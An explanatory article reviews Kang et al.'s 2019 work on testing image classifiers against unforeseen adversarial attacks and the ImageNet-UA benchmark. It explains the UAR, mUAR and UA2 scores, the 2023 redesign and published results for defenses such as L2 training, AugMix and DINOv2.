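# Testing adversarial defenses against unforeseen attacks: the work of Kang et al. (2019) and the ImageNet-UA benchmark

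## Why did testing against known attacks give a false picture of robustness?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on one that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Researchers have been building defenses against such alterations for years, but most papers tested a defense on the same kind of attack its designers had used to build it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected to this practice in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and supplied a method and a score for testing defenses on other kinds of attack. A later revision turned the method into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, named after ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which it runs.

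### Adversarial examples and Lp limits

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it, while a person would still label it correctly. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, shows one made from a photograph of a black swan. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the alteration changes none of them by more than 32. A person still sees a swan, but a standard network confidently misclassifies the image.

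An attack is a procedure that searches for images like this. It needs a limit, because an attacker free to change everything could simply paste in a different picture. The statement of what the attacker may change, and by how much, is the threat model, and most of the literature takes it from a family of mathematical norms written Lp. Think of the image as a long list of numbers, x. At the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels there are 150,528 of them. The attacker may replace x with any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the distortion size. What that permits depends a good deal on p:

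- L∞ limits the largest change to any single value. At ε = 32, every one of the 150,528 values may move by 32 and none may move by 33.
- L2 limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes. At ε = 4,800 an attacker can shift every value by about 12, or push some 350 values across the whole range from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone.
- L1 limits the plain sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. At ε = 612,000 that comes to about 4 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or 2,400 values moved from one extreme to the other.

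Attackers usually search for adversarial images within an L∞ or L2 limit using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit, uses the model's gradient to find the small change that would most help the attacker, and makes that change. If the result falls outside the limit, PGD moves it to the nearest allowed image. It then repeats the process, typically for tens of steps.

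Adversarial training uses the attack to build a defense. At each training step, the designer runs the attack on the current model and then updates the model to label the attacked images correctly. Each step needs fresh images because the model has changed and the old ones may no longer fool it. Formally, the goal is to find the model parameters θ that minimize the average of max L(f(x′), y), where f is the model, L is its loss, y is the true label, and the maximum is over every x′ within the limit.

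Testing on the training attack follows fairly naturally from this recipe. Adversarial training needs a specific attack, so the obvious next step is to check whether the model withstands it. An Lp limit is also easy to write down, which makes results easier to compare across papers. The habit lasted at least until 2022, when Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, still described existing defenses as typically assuming an attacker who keeps to a known threat model.

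### The argument for unforeseen attacks

Real attackers have no reason to stay within an Lp limit. OpenAI's post cites fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers, which researchers had already used to fool classifiers. A sticker can change a small patch of a scene by any amount, so it can exceed any modest L∞ limit, but people can still tell what else is in the scene. Small rotations and shifts can also change pixel values a lot without changing much to the eye. Moving a picture sideways by a pixel or two can greatly change the values along every sharp edge, and a person will barely notice. Models hardened against L∞ attacks still fail on such changes.

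Timing is also a problem, because the defender has to build first and the attacker can then respond. In the 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. When the blockers catch up, the advertisers change the ads again. In issue 10 of its *ML Safety Newsletter*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit where several of the paper's authors work, compares such attacks to zero-day attacks in computer security, which exploit a flaw before the defenders know it exists.

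An unforeseen attack is one whose form the designer of the defense did not know or use, and which leaves the true label unchanged. Without the second condition, an attacker could succeed by, for example, completely painting over a swan in an image.

Robustness to one kind of attack does not always carry over to another, though a model that has stopped reacting to faint noise might rely on sturdier features of the image and so be harder to fool in general. A graph in OpenAI's post shows an example. As the group trained models against stronger L∞ attacks, accuracy at first rose against both L∞ and L1 attacks. With further hardening, accuracy against the L1 attack fell while accuracy against the L∞ attack stayed about the same. Testing only on L∞ would have missed this drop. OpenAI says that testing on a single type gives "a false sense of security". Adding an L2 test to the usual L∞ one helps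 little, since the group found that the two give very similar information.

### The transfer study of May 2019

The same five researchers had already measured the problem on a larger scale that May. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked when and how much robustness to one type of attack transfers to others. They used ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer network, and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. They kept the images at full resolution because they believed two of their attacks needed it.

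The study's 32 attacks are five types, each at six or seven sizes. Three types are the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. The JPEG attack also uses an L∞ limit, but applies it to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode an image instead of to the pixels. The elastic attack warps the image by giving each pixel the color of a point a short distance away. A smoothing filter over these displacements makes neighboring pixels move together, as if the image were printed on rubber and stretched.

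For each attack type, the group trained models across the full range of attack sizes, then tested every model against every attack to get a grid of accuracies. The training attacks altered each image to push the model's prediction toward a wrong class, picked at random from the other 99, with a size drawn at random between zero and that model's maximum. The models trained only on attacked images. Attacks ran for more optimization steps in testing than in training (50 instead of 10 for most types, and 100 instead of 30 for warping), so that a model would not appear robust just because the attack had stopped too early.

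The clearest result came from elastic attacks, which warp the image. Training against elastic attacks of size 4 and above generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes and lowered it against all the other attacks. Some of that drop may be a general loss of accuracy rather than a specific trade-off between warping and noise, since training against strong attacks tends to lower accuracy on clean images too. The distinction hardly matters to someone deploying the model, because either way it is more vulnerable to the other attacks.

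The comparison between L2 and L∞ training was closer. Models trained on L2 attacks did slightly worse than L∞-trained models against L∞ attacks, and better against all the others. Against the stronger half of the 32 attacks, a single L2 setting (ε = 4,800) matched or beat L∞ training, even when the best L∞ setting was chosen for each attack. Kang and colleagues treat this as some evidence that L2 training is "weakly better", which seems about right for one network on one dataset. The finding was still awkward for the field, which usually used L∞.

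The size of an attack mattered as much as its type. An ε of 4 means something quite different for warping than for L∞ noise, so a careless choice of range can produce misleading conclusions. Kang et al. chose ranges that start at a size so small that training against it barely reduces accuracy on clean images, and end at one that either sharply reduces the accuracy of models trained against it or alters the image enough to confuse people. To show the effect of a poorly chosen range, they removed the small L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large L∞ and L2 attacks from their own results. L1 then looked like a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, and training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against warping. Neither impression held over the full range, where training on the other types did defend against weak warping. Robustness therefore transfers between attack types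 to some extent, but the transfer can shrink or turn negative as the attacks get larger.

The models probably look more robust here than they would if any mistake counted as a success, because each attack had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. The accuracies under elastic attack are the least certain in the grid, because the group was not confident that its search for the best warp had fully succeeded, even with the extra steps. That uncertainty does not affect the finding that elastic training lowered accuracy against the other four attack types.

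### Training on several attacks at once

If training on one attack does not protect a model against the others, a designer might train on all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) examined that idea in April, a month before the transfer study, and found that it involves a trade-off.

Tramèr and Boneh analyzed an artificial classification task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label with high probability, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it. A classifier can do well by reading the strong feature or by adding up the weak ones. An L∞ attacker can change every feature by a tiny amount, which is enough to reverse the sum of the weak features but barely moves the strong one. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but the total change it is allowed is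 far too small to shift the sum of so many weak ones. One of the two attackers can therefore defeat the classifier whichever features it relies on. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for suitable attack sizes, no classifier can get its error, averaged over the two attacks, below one half, the error of a classifier that always answers +1. They proved a nearly identical result for L∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts.

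Photographs are much messier than these simple distributions, and Tramèr and Boneh say the distributions need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. But they found a similar trade-off on real data, in both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (very small color pictures). Models trained on several attacks together usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained on each attack separately. The worst case was MNIST with L∞, L1 and L2 attacks combined, where accuracy fell to 52%. This was partly due to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause attacks to fail, so the model looks robust when it is not. The MNIST model seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that used its gradients, but attacks that didn't use gradients showed that it was vulnerable. Even a model that resists each attack separately may fail against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh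 built attacks that combine a little L∞ noise with a little rotation, and these lowered accuracy further.

Both studies compare attack types and report trade-offs, but they address different questions. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one model can withstand several attacks when its designer knows them all and trains on them. Kang and colleagues trained against a single type and tested on the others. They also used larger images and a range of sizes for each attack, where earlier transfer studies had used single sizes. The two sets of results are still consistent. The impossibility proof and OpenAI's graph both involve L∞ and L1 attacks, although this does not show that the same mechanism is at work in both. And if training on a known list of attacks reduces accuracy and leaves mixtures uncovered, a good score on that list is weak evidence of robustness to attacks outside it. Measuring that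 robustness requires a test with attacks kept out of training.

### Versions of the paper and publication status

Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Brown and Jacob Steinhardt released their paper in August 2019, and OpenAI published its post about the work on August 22. The first version of the paper introduced the score UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which compares a model's performance against an attack with that of models trained on that attack. A rewritten version in June 2020 added the name ImageNet-UA and a summary score, mUAR.

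In 2023 a larger team rebuilt the benchmark, with Max Kaufmann, then at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, as lead author. The October 2023 revision lists eleven authors, not including Tom Brown. The team provided nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and a different score, UA2. The Center for AI Safety described this in its newsletter as a "significant update" to the earlier work. The attacks, data and score all changed, so results from 2020 and 2023 are not comparable. Because the title stayed the same, a citation that gives only the title and the year 2019 may refer to any of the three texts.

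It is not clear that any venue accepted the paper. CISPA, a German research center for information security, lists the 2023 text under another title, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, with Brown again listed as an author. The record's journal field contains "ICLR", the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. But CISPA's site dates the text to 23 September 2023, which fits a submission better than an acceptance, because ICLR takes submissions in the autumn and meets in the spring. No other record of an acceptance has turned up, at ICLR or elsewhere, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper by Kang and colleagues only as a preprint.

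## How does the test score a model against attacks it was not trained on?

Testing a model against unforeseen attacks requires a varied set of attacks and a fair way to compare results across them, because some attacks are much harder to withstand than others. The code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released with the 2019 paper contains ten attacks: L∞, L2 and L1, three JPEG variants, and attacks based on warping, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Someone who trained a model on the L∞ attack can then test it on the other nine.

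### How the attacks work

Graphics programs draw fog by feeding random numbers into a formula. Random fog usually lowers a classifier's accuracy only moderately. The fog attack uses a similar formula but chooses the numbers by following the model's gradient. The picture still looks foggy, but the fog is placed to do the most harm to the model's accuracy.

The other attacks outside the Lp family work the same way. Kaufmann and colleagues write an attacked image as A(x, δ), where x is the original image, δ is a list of settings and A is the function that applies the distortion. PGD searches for the settings that most increase the model's loss, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. This limit applies to the settings, so the pixels may change a lot. The function has to be differentiable because PGD needs a gradient to follow.

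What the settings control depends on the attack:

- Fog uses the diamond-square algorithm, which builds a cloudy texture by filling in a grid from coarse to fine. The attack optimizes the algorithm's parameters.
- Snow scatters points over a blank grid and runs a filter over them to turn each one into a flake. The attack sets the intensity of each flake.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with small striped patches, again starting from scattered points whose values the attack adjusts.
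- JPEG sets the compression values and Elastic sets the pixel displacements, as in the May 2019 transfer study. Elastic's limit applies before the smoothing step.

In the 2023 results, optimizing the attacks' settings lowered accuracy far more than choosing them at random. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of images correctly under random versions of that year's eight main attacks, and 1.6% under optimized versions. In a separate comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search lowered it to 7.2%.

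The L1 attack changes pixels directly but needs a different optimizer. PGD must find the nearest allowed image, which is complicated when the image must satisfy the L1 limit and keep every pixel value within its normal range. Kang et al. used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm instead. At each step, it ranks the pixel values by the size of their gradients and moves the top ones to 0 or 255, whichever worsens the model's prediction, until the total change reaches the L1 limit. The last value may move only part of the way. The algorithm then averages the result with the images from earlier steps, giving the new one a weight of 1/t at step t. An average of allowed images is also allowed, so the algorithm never has to correct a step.

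### Calibrating the distortion sizes

Values of ε are not comparable across attacks, so the 2019 method uses Adversarial Training Accuracy to put attacks on a comparable footing. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that models adversarially trained on attack A reach against A at size ε. The best model for a given size was usually trained with a somewhat larger maximum size, because training uses random sizes, most of which fall below the maximum.

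As in the transfer study, the attack sizes range from one that has little effect to one that defeats a trained model or confuses people. At the smallest published sizes, ATA is between 84.0% and 85.9% for all ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, the group kept increasing the size until the trained model's accuracy fell below 40%. Attack sizes are best judged by eye on well-defended models. According to OpenAI's post, an attack with a large budget uses it only when the defense is strong, so the same ε looks much milder on an undefended model.

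The sizes double from the smallest to the largest. For L∞ they are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the corresponding ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9. Six evenly spaced sizes over the same range would include five above 7, leaving weak attacks almost untested. Doubling covers both weak and strong attacks with few sizes, which is useful because each additional size requires training another network.

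For every other attack, Kang et al. picked six sizes whose ATA values are close to the L∞ ones. For Gabor, the paper's example, the sizes are 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, skipping 50, 100 and 200. The corresponding ATA values are 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7 and 14.6, each within five points of its L∞ counterpart.

Fog matches L∞ much less closely. A fog-trained model still classifies 64.7% of images correctly at size six, the largest, compared with 12.9% for L∞, presumably because any thicker fog would also hide the object from people. So even after calibration, size six is a much easier test for some attacks than for others.

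### UAR and mUAR

Unforeseen Attack Robustness compares a model M with those trained references over all six sizes:

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc(A, ε, M) is the accuracy of model M against attack A at size ε. A UAR near 100 means that a model not trained on an attack does about as well against it as a reference model that was. The score can exceed 100 because a better network may be more accurate than the reference model.

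Here is an invented model tested against the elastic attack, next to the published ATA values:

| Elastic size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ATA (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Invented model (%) | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 215 |

The model's UAR is 100 × 215 / 402.3, or 53.4. Testing only the two smallest sizes would have given 88.7, making the model look nearly as good as one trained on warping. Testing only the two largest would have given 6.3.

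The formula adds the accuracies before dividing, which gives more weight to the weaker attacks, where ATA is higher. Dividing at each size and then averaging the six ratios would give this model 44.0, but that method is unreliable when ATA is very small. Against the main JPEG attack at its largest size, ATA is 1.1%, so a model with only 2.2% accuracy would get a ratio of 200.

In 2019 the result was a separate UAR for each attack. OpenAI's post suggested that researchers start with L1, the L2 version of JPEG, Elastic and Fog. The 2020 version fixed a set of six attacks and averaged them:

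mUAR(M) = ⅙ × [UAR(L1, M) + UAR(Elastic, M) + UAR(JPEG, M) + UAR(Fog, M) + UAR(Snow, M) + UAR(Gabor, M)]

The average excludes L∞ and L2 because they are the attacks that designers most often train on. Kang and colleagues published the ATA values, so anyone can calculate these scores by running the attacks, without adversarial training.

### The 2023 redesign

Kaufmann and colleagues kept the idea of held-out attacks and replaced nearly everything else.

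| | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main images | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | Full ImageNet |
| Attacks in the main score | No fixed set | Six | Eight |
| Sizes per attack | Six | Six | One, from three levels |
| Compared with trained models? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | UAR for each attack | mUAR | UA2 |

The score is based on eight core attacks from the full set of nineteen: JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Wood lays concentric rings over the image, like wood grain. Glitch grays the image out, cuts it into horizontal bands and shifts the color channels within each band. Kaleidoscope adds colored polygons, and Pixel makes blocks of the image look low-resolution. The team chose these eight because they are diverse and effective against models of different sizes.

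The other eleven attacks are for tuning defenses and more thorough testing. This group now includes Fog, along with attacks that blur the image, swirl it or put gray bars across it. The team counts every attack except Elastic as new, though the 2019 code already included versions of JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy is the plain average over the eight core attacks:

UA2(f) = ⅛ × Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

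Here f is the model and ε_A is the one size fixed for attack A. Each attack has a low, medium and high size, and "UA2" without a qualifier means medium. A UA2 of 20 means the model classified 20% of attacked images correctly, averaged over the eight attacks. UA2 is easier to interpret than UAR and needs no reference models, which would take a lot of compute to train on full ImageNet. The attacks' random starting points hardly affect the score. Over five repeats, its standard deviation was 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for one trained on L2 attacks.

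However, the headline score no longer covers a range of sizes. The invented model above scored very well or very badly depending on which sizes were counted, and a score from a single medium size could mislead in the same way. Researchers can also calculate UA2 at the low and high levels, but Kaufmann and colleagues focus on medium in their own results.

### Checking the images with people

An attack counts as unforeseen only if it leaves the true label unchanged, so the 2023 team checked whether people could still label the images. Paid raters saw clean and attacked images from 200 ImageNet classes, and for each image they either picked a label from a list or marked it as too corrupted. Four people rated each image, and the team used the majority answer.

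The paper reports that raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones, although its eight rows for individual attacks average 90.75%. Accuracy was between 90.0% and 93.4% for seven of the attacks and 80.2% for Glitch. Raters marked 16% of the Glitch images as too corrupted.

These numbers show that most medium-size attacks leave the object recognizable. They probably overstate how easy the images are, since raters were told that one of the listed labels was present, and picking from a short list is easier than naming an object from scratch. A model choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes has a harder task. Glitch is a weakness in the benchmark because some of a model's apparent failures on it may be due to damage to the image.

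### Objections to a fixed list

Because the attacks are public, a designer could train a model on the eight core attacks and get a high UA2 without making it any more robust to a ninth. The benchmark's rules therefore forbid defenders from using the core attacks. Defenders must also let the tester compute gradients, so that a model can't score well through gradient masking. Designers can tune on the eleven extra attacks instead. Kang et al. have never presented their list as exhaustive, and OpenAI's post offered its four attacks only as a starting point.

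The rule against training on the core attacks is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that those attacks are unforeseen. A team that tries twenty defenses and publishes the one with the best UA2 has tuned to the core attacks without training on any of them. The tuning attacks also resemble some of the core ones. Whirlpool and Elastic both move pixels around, for instance, so a defense tuned on Whirlpool has already been tuned against a kind of warping before it is tested on Elastic.

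Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) handle the same problem by disclosure in *MultiRobustBench*. Their leaderboard accepts defenses trained on some of the test attacks and lists the percentage of test attacks each was trained on. This seems more realistic than a ban nobody can enforce. They also plan to add new attacks over time, though scores from before and after an update would be hard to compare.

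An average can also hide a model's worst failure. A model with 35% accuracy against each of the eight core attacks has a UA2 of 35, and so does a model with 40% against seven of them and 0% against the eighth. But an attacker who discovers the second model's weakness can beat it every time. The average reflects how a model would do against an attacker who picks methods at random, while real attackers will usually prefer a method that works.

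*MultiRobustBench* shows how much average and worst-case scores can differ. It tests sixteen models on CIFAR-10 against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, and divides a model's accuracy on each attack by that of a small network trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100. A different model had the best worst-case score, which counts only a model's lowest ratio, at 3.30.

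Worst-case scores are not useful for comparing models if one attack is so strong that every model fails, because all the scores are then near zero. It makes more sense to publish the accuracy for each attack next to the average, as Kaufmann and colleagues do for their main results.

Dai and colleagues also criticize mUAR by name, because it weights every attack type equally even though some are harder than others. Calibration was supposed to reduce that difference. It did for Gabor but largely failed for Fog, so the objection has some force. They also object to plain average accuracy on similar grounds, and that objection applies even more to UA2, which doesn't adjust for difficulty at all. An attack that defeats every model adds close to zero to every score, so the easier attacks decide the ranking.

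Unlike UA2, UAR also depends on its reference models, which are ResNet-50s from 2019. If better training had raised every elastic ATA value by a tenth, the invented model's UAR would drop from 53.4 to 48.6 without any change in the model. Rankings on a single attack would stay the same, because every model's score has the same denominator. Rankings by mUAR could change, since a higher ATA for one attack reduces that attack's influence on the average. *MultiRobustBench* also uses a fixed reference, a ResNet-18, and describes this as an advantage because the score then also reflects gains from better architectures. That is fair if the goal is to find the most robust model, but less helpful for judging a training method, since a bigger network can raise the score by itself.

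All these scores also depend on the attacks finding the worst settings they can, and an attack that fails to do so makes the model look more robust than it is. Kaufmann and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large image model, against L∞ attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4. Its accuracy was 15.3% under ordinary PGD and 0.0% under stronger attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set that needs no tuning. For a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks, the same switch lowered accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks all use ordinary PGD, so a UA2 score is best read as an upper limit, and it may overstate some models' robustness much more than others'.

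Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that any one-time test is enough. They argue that new attacks will keep appearing and that no single model is likely to withstand them all, so a defense should include a way to update the model quickly. They call this adversarial resilience. A resilient defense keeps its error below one threshold on known attacks and below a looser threshold on a new attack. Soon after the new attack appears, the defense must bring the error back under the stricter threshold, and accuracy on clean images must stay high throughout. Of these requirements, UAR and UA2 measure only the model's performance against a new attack before anyone has updated the model.

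## What did the experiments find about existing defenses?

Kang and colleagues first ran the benchmark on a large scale in 2020. They adversarially trained 48 models on ImageNet-100 using eight attacks (L∞, L2, L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) and tested every model against all eight. The test attacks ran for 200 steps, compared with 10 to 30 in training, and each was designed to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class. Stopping the test attacks after 50 steps barely changed the results.

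### L∞ and L2 training in 2020

The table shows some of the 2020 results. UAR compares a model with models trained on the attack being tested, and mUAR is the average UAR over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
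| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 jointly, ε = 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

As the distortion size ε used in L∞ adversarial training rose from 4 to 32, UAR against L∞ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while mUAR, the average over the six held-out attacks, fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The ε = 32 model does about as well against the held-out attacks as the ε = 1 model, and its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. A designer who tested only on L∞ would still think it was one of the best models.

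Kang and colleagues think strong L∞ training makes a model fit L∞ noise at the expense of everything else. Lower clean accuracy probably explains part of the drop in mUAR, since a model that gets worse at clean images also gets worse at attacked ones. But between ε = 4 and ε = 32, clean accuracy fell by about 16% while mUAR fell by 25%, so lower clean accuracy can't easily explain all of it. mUAR is flat between ε = 4 and ε = 8, the largest L∞ training size in the 2023 results, and drops only above that.

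UAR against L2 attacks falls from 73.6 to 41.9 as L∞ training gets stronger, which is surprising because OpenAI's 2019 post played down the value of adding an L2 test to the usual L∞ one. An L2 test would have caught this problem without any new attacks.

L2 training did much better, raising mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. A score of 50.7 means the model is roughly half as accurate, on average, as models trained on each attack. Kang and colleagues write in the abstract that current defenses provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks", which is hard to reconcile with this result. It would have been fairer to say that the robustness is far from sufficient, since models trained on the attack they face all score above 80, and many score above 90.

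The average also hides some failures. L2 training substantially improved UAR against every attack except Fog. This may be because fog washes out contrast over large areas, while L2 training mostly deals with fine changes to pixels, but the study didn't test that explanation. The exception matters because self-driving cars have to cope with bad weather, which is partly why Kang and colleagues included Fog. Large distortions are another weakness. One L2-trained model seemed to withstand small elastic warps well but lost its robustness when the warps got larger.

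### Training on two attacks at once

The group also tried joint training, which runs two attacks on each image and updates the model on whichever result has the higher loss. Combining L∞ and L2 took twice the compute of L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

Joint training on other pairs of attacks did worse. A model trained on Elastic alone at size 8 had a UAR of 91 against Elastic, but adding L∞ attacks of size 16 to the training lowered this to 43. A model trained jointly on L∞ and L1 at their largest sizes scored 62 against L1, compared with 87 for a model trained on L1 alone.

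These results fit the trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh described, but training problems may also have played a part. The model trained jointly on L∞ and L1 scored 44 against L∞, while the model trained only on L1 scored 59. A trade-off between the two attacks would not by itself predict that adding L∞ attacks to the training would make the model worse at resisting them.

### Data augmentation

Kang and colleagues also tested eight models trained without any attacks. The best was a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image. AugMix raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. It helped against five of the six held-out attacks, but UAR against JPEG stayed at 1.8. Extra data helped less. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

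Kang and colleagues call these methods promising. They need far less computation than adversarial training, which computes at least ten extra gradients for every update. But even the weakest L∞ training, at ε = 1, reached an mUAR of 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. The comparison is rough because the AugMix model was trained on all of ImageNet and the L∞ model on a tenth of its classes.

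### The 2023 results

Kaufmann and colleagues tested a much wider range of models in 2023. Their score, UA2, is plain average accuracy over eight core attacks at medium size, so the numbers below are not comparable with mUAR. An attack size of 4/255 means that each pixel value can change by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
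|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (ε = 5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
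| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

CutMix is an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. Swin, ConvNeXt-V2 and ViT are newer network designs than ResNet. DINOv2 is a ViT trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images.

L2 training again beat L∞ training on a ResNet-50, scoring 13.9 against 10.0, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as the stronger baseline. The lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2 and the L∞ model 10.4. The 2020 results may still justify the recommendation, but the 2023 ImageNet scores add little support.

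DINOv2's first place also depends on a single attack. It beats the L∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points overall, but without Kaleidoscope it would score 25.1 to the ViT's 28.3. Kaleidoscope is an odd attack to decide the ranking, because it sharply lowers some models' accuracy even without being optimized. Random Kaleidoscope patterns lower an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%, while random JPEG changes leave it at 74.3%. A high Kaleidoscope score may therefore reflect an ability to recognize partly covered objects more than resistance to an adversary.

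On average, the newer models do well without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that progress in computer vision has brought at least some robustness to unforeseen attacks, whereas standard training does little for Lp robustness. ConvNeXt-V2 has a UA2 of 19.1, compared with 10.6 for its predecessor at the same size, 198 million parameters. The newer version adds self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from images without labels, and a new normalization layer.

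### Combined training methods on CIFAR-10

Some of the larger gains in the 2023 version come from CIFAR-10, where training takes less compute. PixMix, an augmentation that mixes training images with fractals and similar patterns, reached a UA2 of only 15.0 by itself. Adding it to L∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4 to 47.4 and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Improving both is unusual, because most ways of making a model more robust lower its clean accuracy.

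Kaufmann and colleagues also tested Meta Noise Generation, which trains a second network to produce useful noise for training against several Lp attacks at once. It scored 51.1 on UA2, 11.3 points above the best Lp-trained model in their appendix, an L∞-trained model that scored 39.8. In the main text, they give the best Lp-trained model's score as 21.4, which would make the gain nearly 30 points.

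Even 11.3 may be too high. Elsewhere in the paper, an L2-trained model scores 45.8 on the same benchmark. An L∞-trained model reaches 51.5, matching Meta Noise Generation with a simpler training method but a thousand times as many images, produced by an image generator. The 21.4 model is suspicious in any case. Its clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as an undefended model's, although it is listed as trained on L2 perturbations twice as large as those used for the 45.8 model, which has a clean accuracy of 82.3%.

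### Comparison with random corruptions

ImageNet-C is an older test that applies random corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad weather, to ImageNet photographs. It ranks models very differently from UA2. In the table, lower ImageNet-C error is better, and the third column shows accuracy under random versions of the eight core attacks.

| ResNet-50 trained with | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy, random versions | UA2 |
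|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L∞ attacks (8/255) | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2 attacks (ε = 5) | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

AugMix does well on ImageNet-C but scores only 3.5 on UA2. The L2-trained model has the worst ImageNet-C error in the table but the best UA2 score. The third column follows ImageNet-C fairly closely, so optimization seems to matter more here than the kind of distortion.

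The adversarially trained models do poorly on random distortions partly because they are less accurate on clean images to begin with. Under the random distortions, the L2-trained model keeps 77% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 73%. L2 training makes a model worse at recognizing images in general, but it doesn't seem to make it unusually sensitive to random distortions. The general loss of accuracy is still a serious drawback for anyone who expects bad weather more often than attacks.

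The AugMix result looks much weaker than in 2020, when mUAR rose by ten points. One likely reason is that mUAR includes small attack sizes, while UA2 uses only medium ones. The 2020 attacks also had to make the model predict a particular wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand.

### DINOv2 and gradient masking

The top score is the weakest point in the 2023 results, because AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's L∞ accuracy to zero. AutoAttack's first component, essentially PGD with momentum and automatic step sizes, was enough to lower it from 15.3% to 0.8%. The gradients were therefore still useful for attacking the model, but ordinary PGD had used them poorly.

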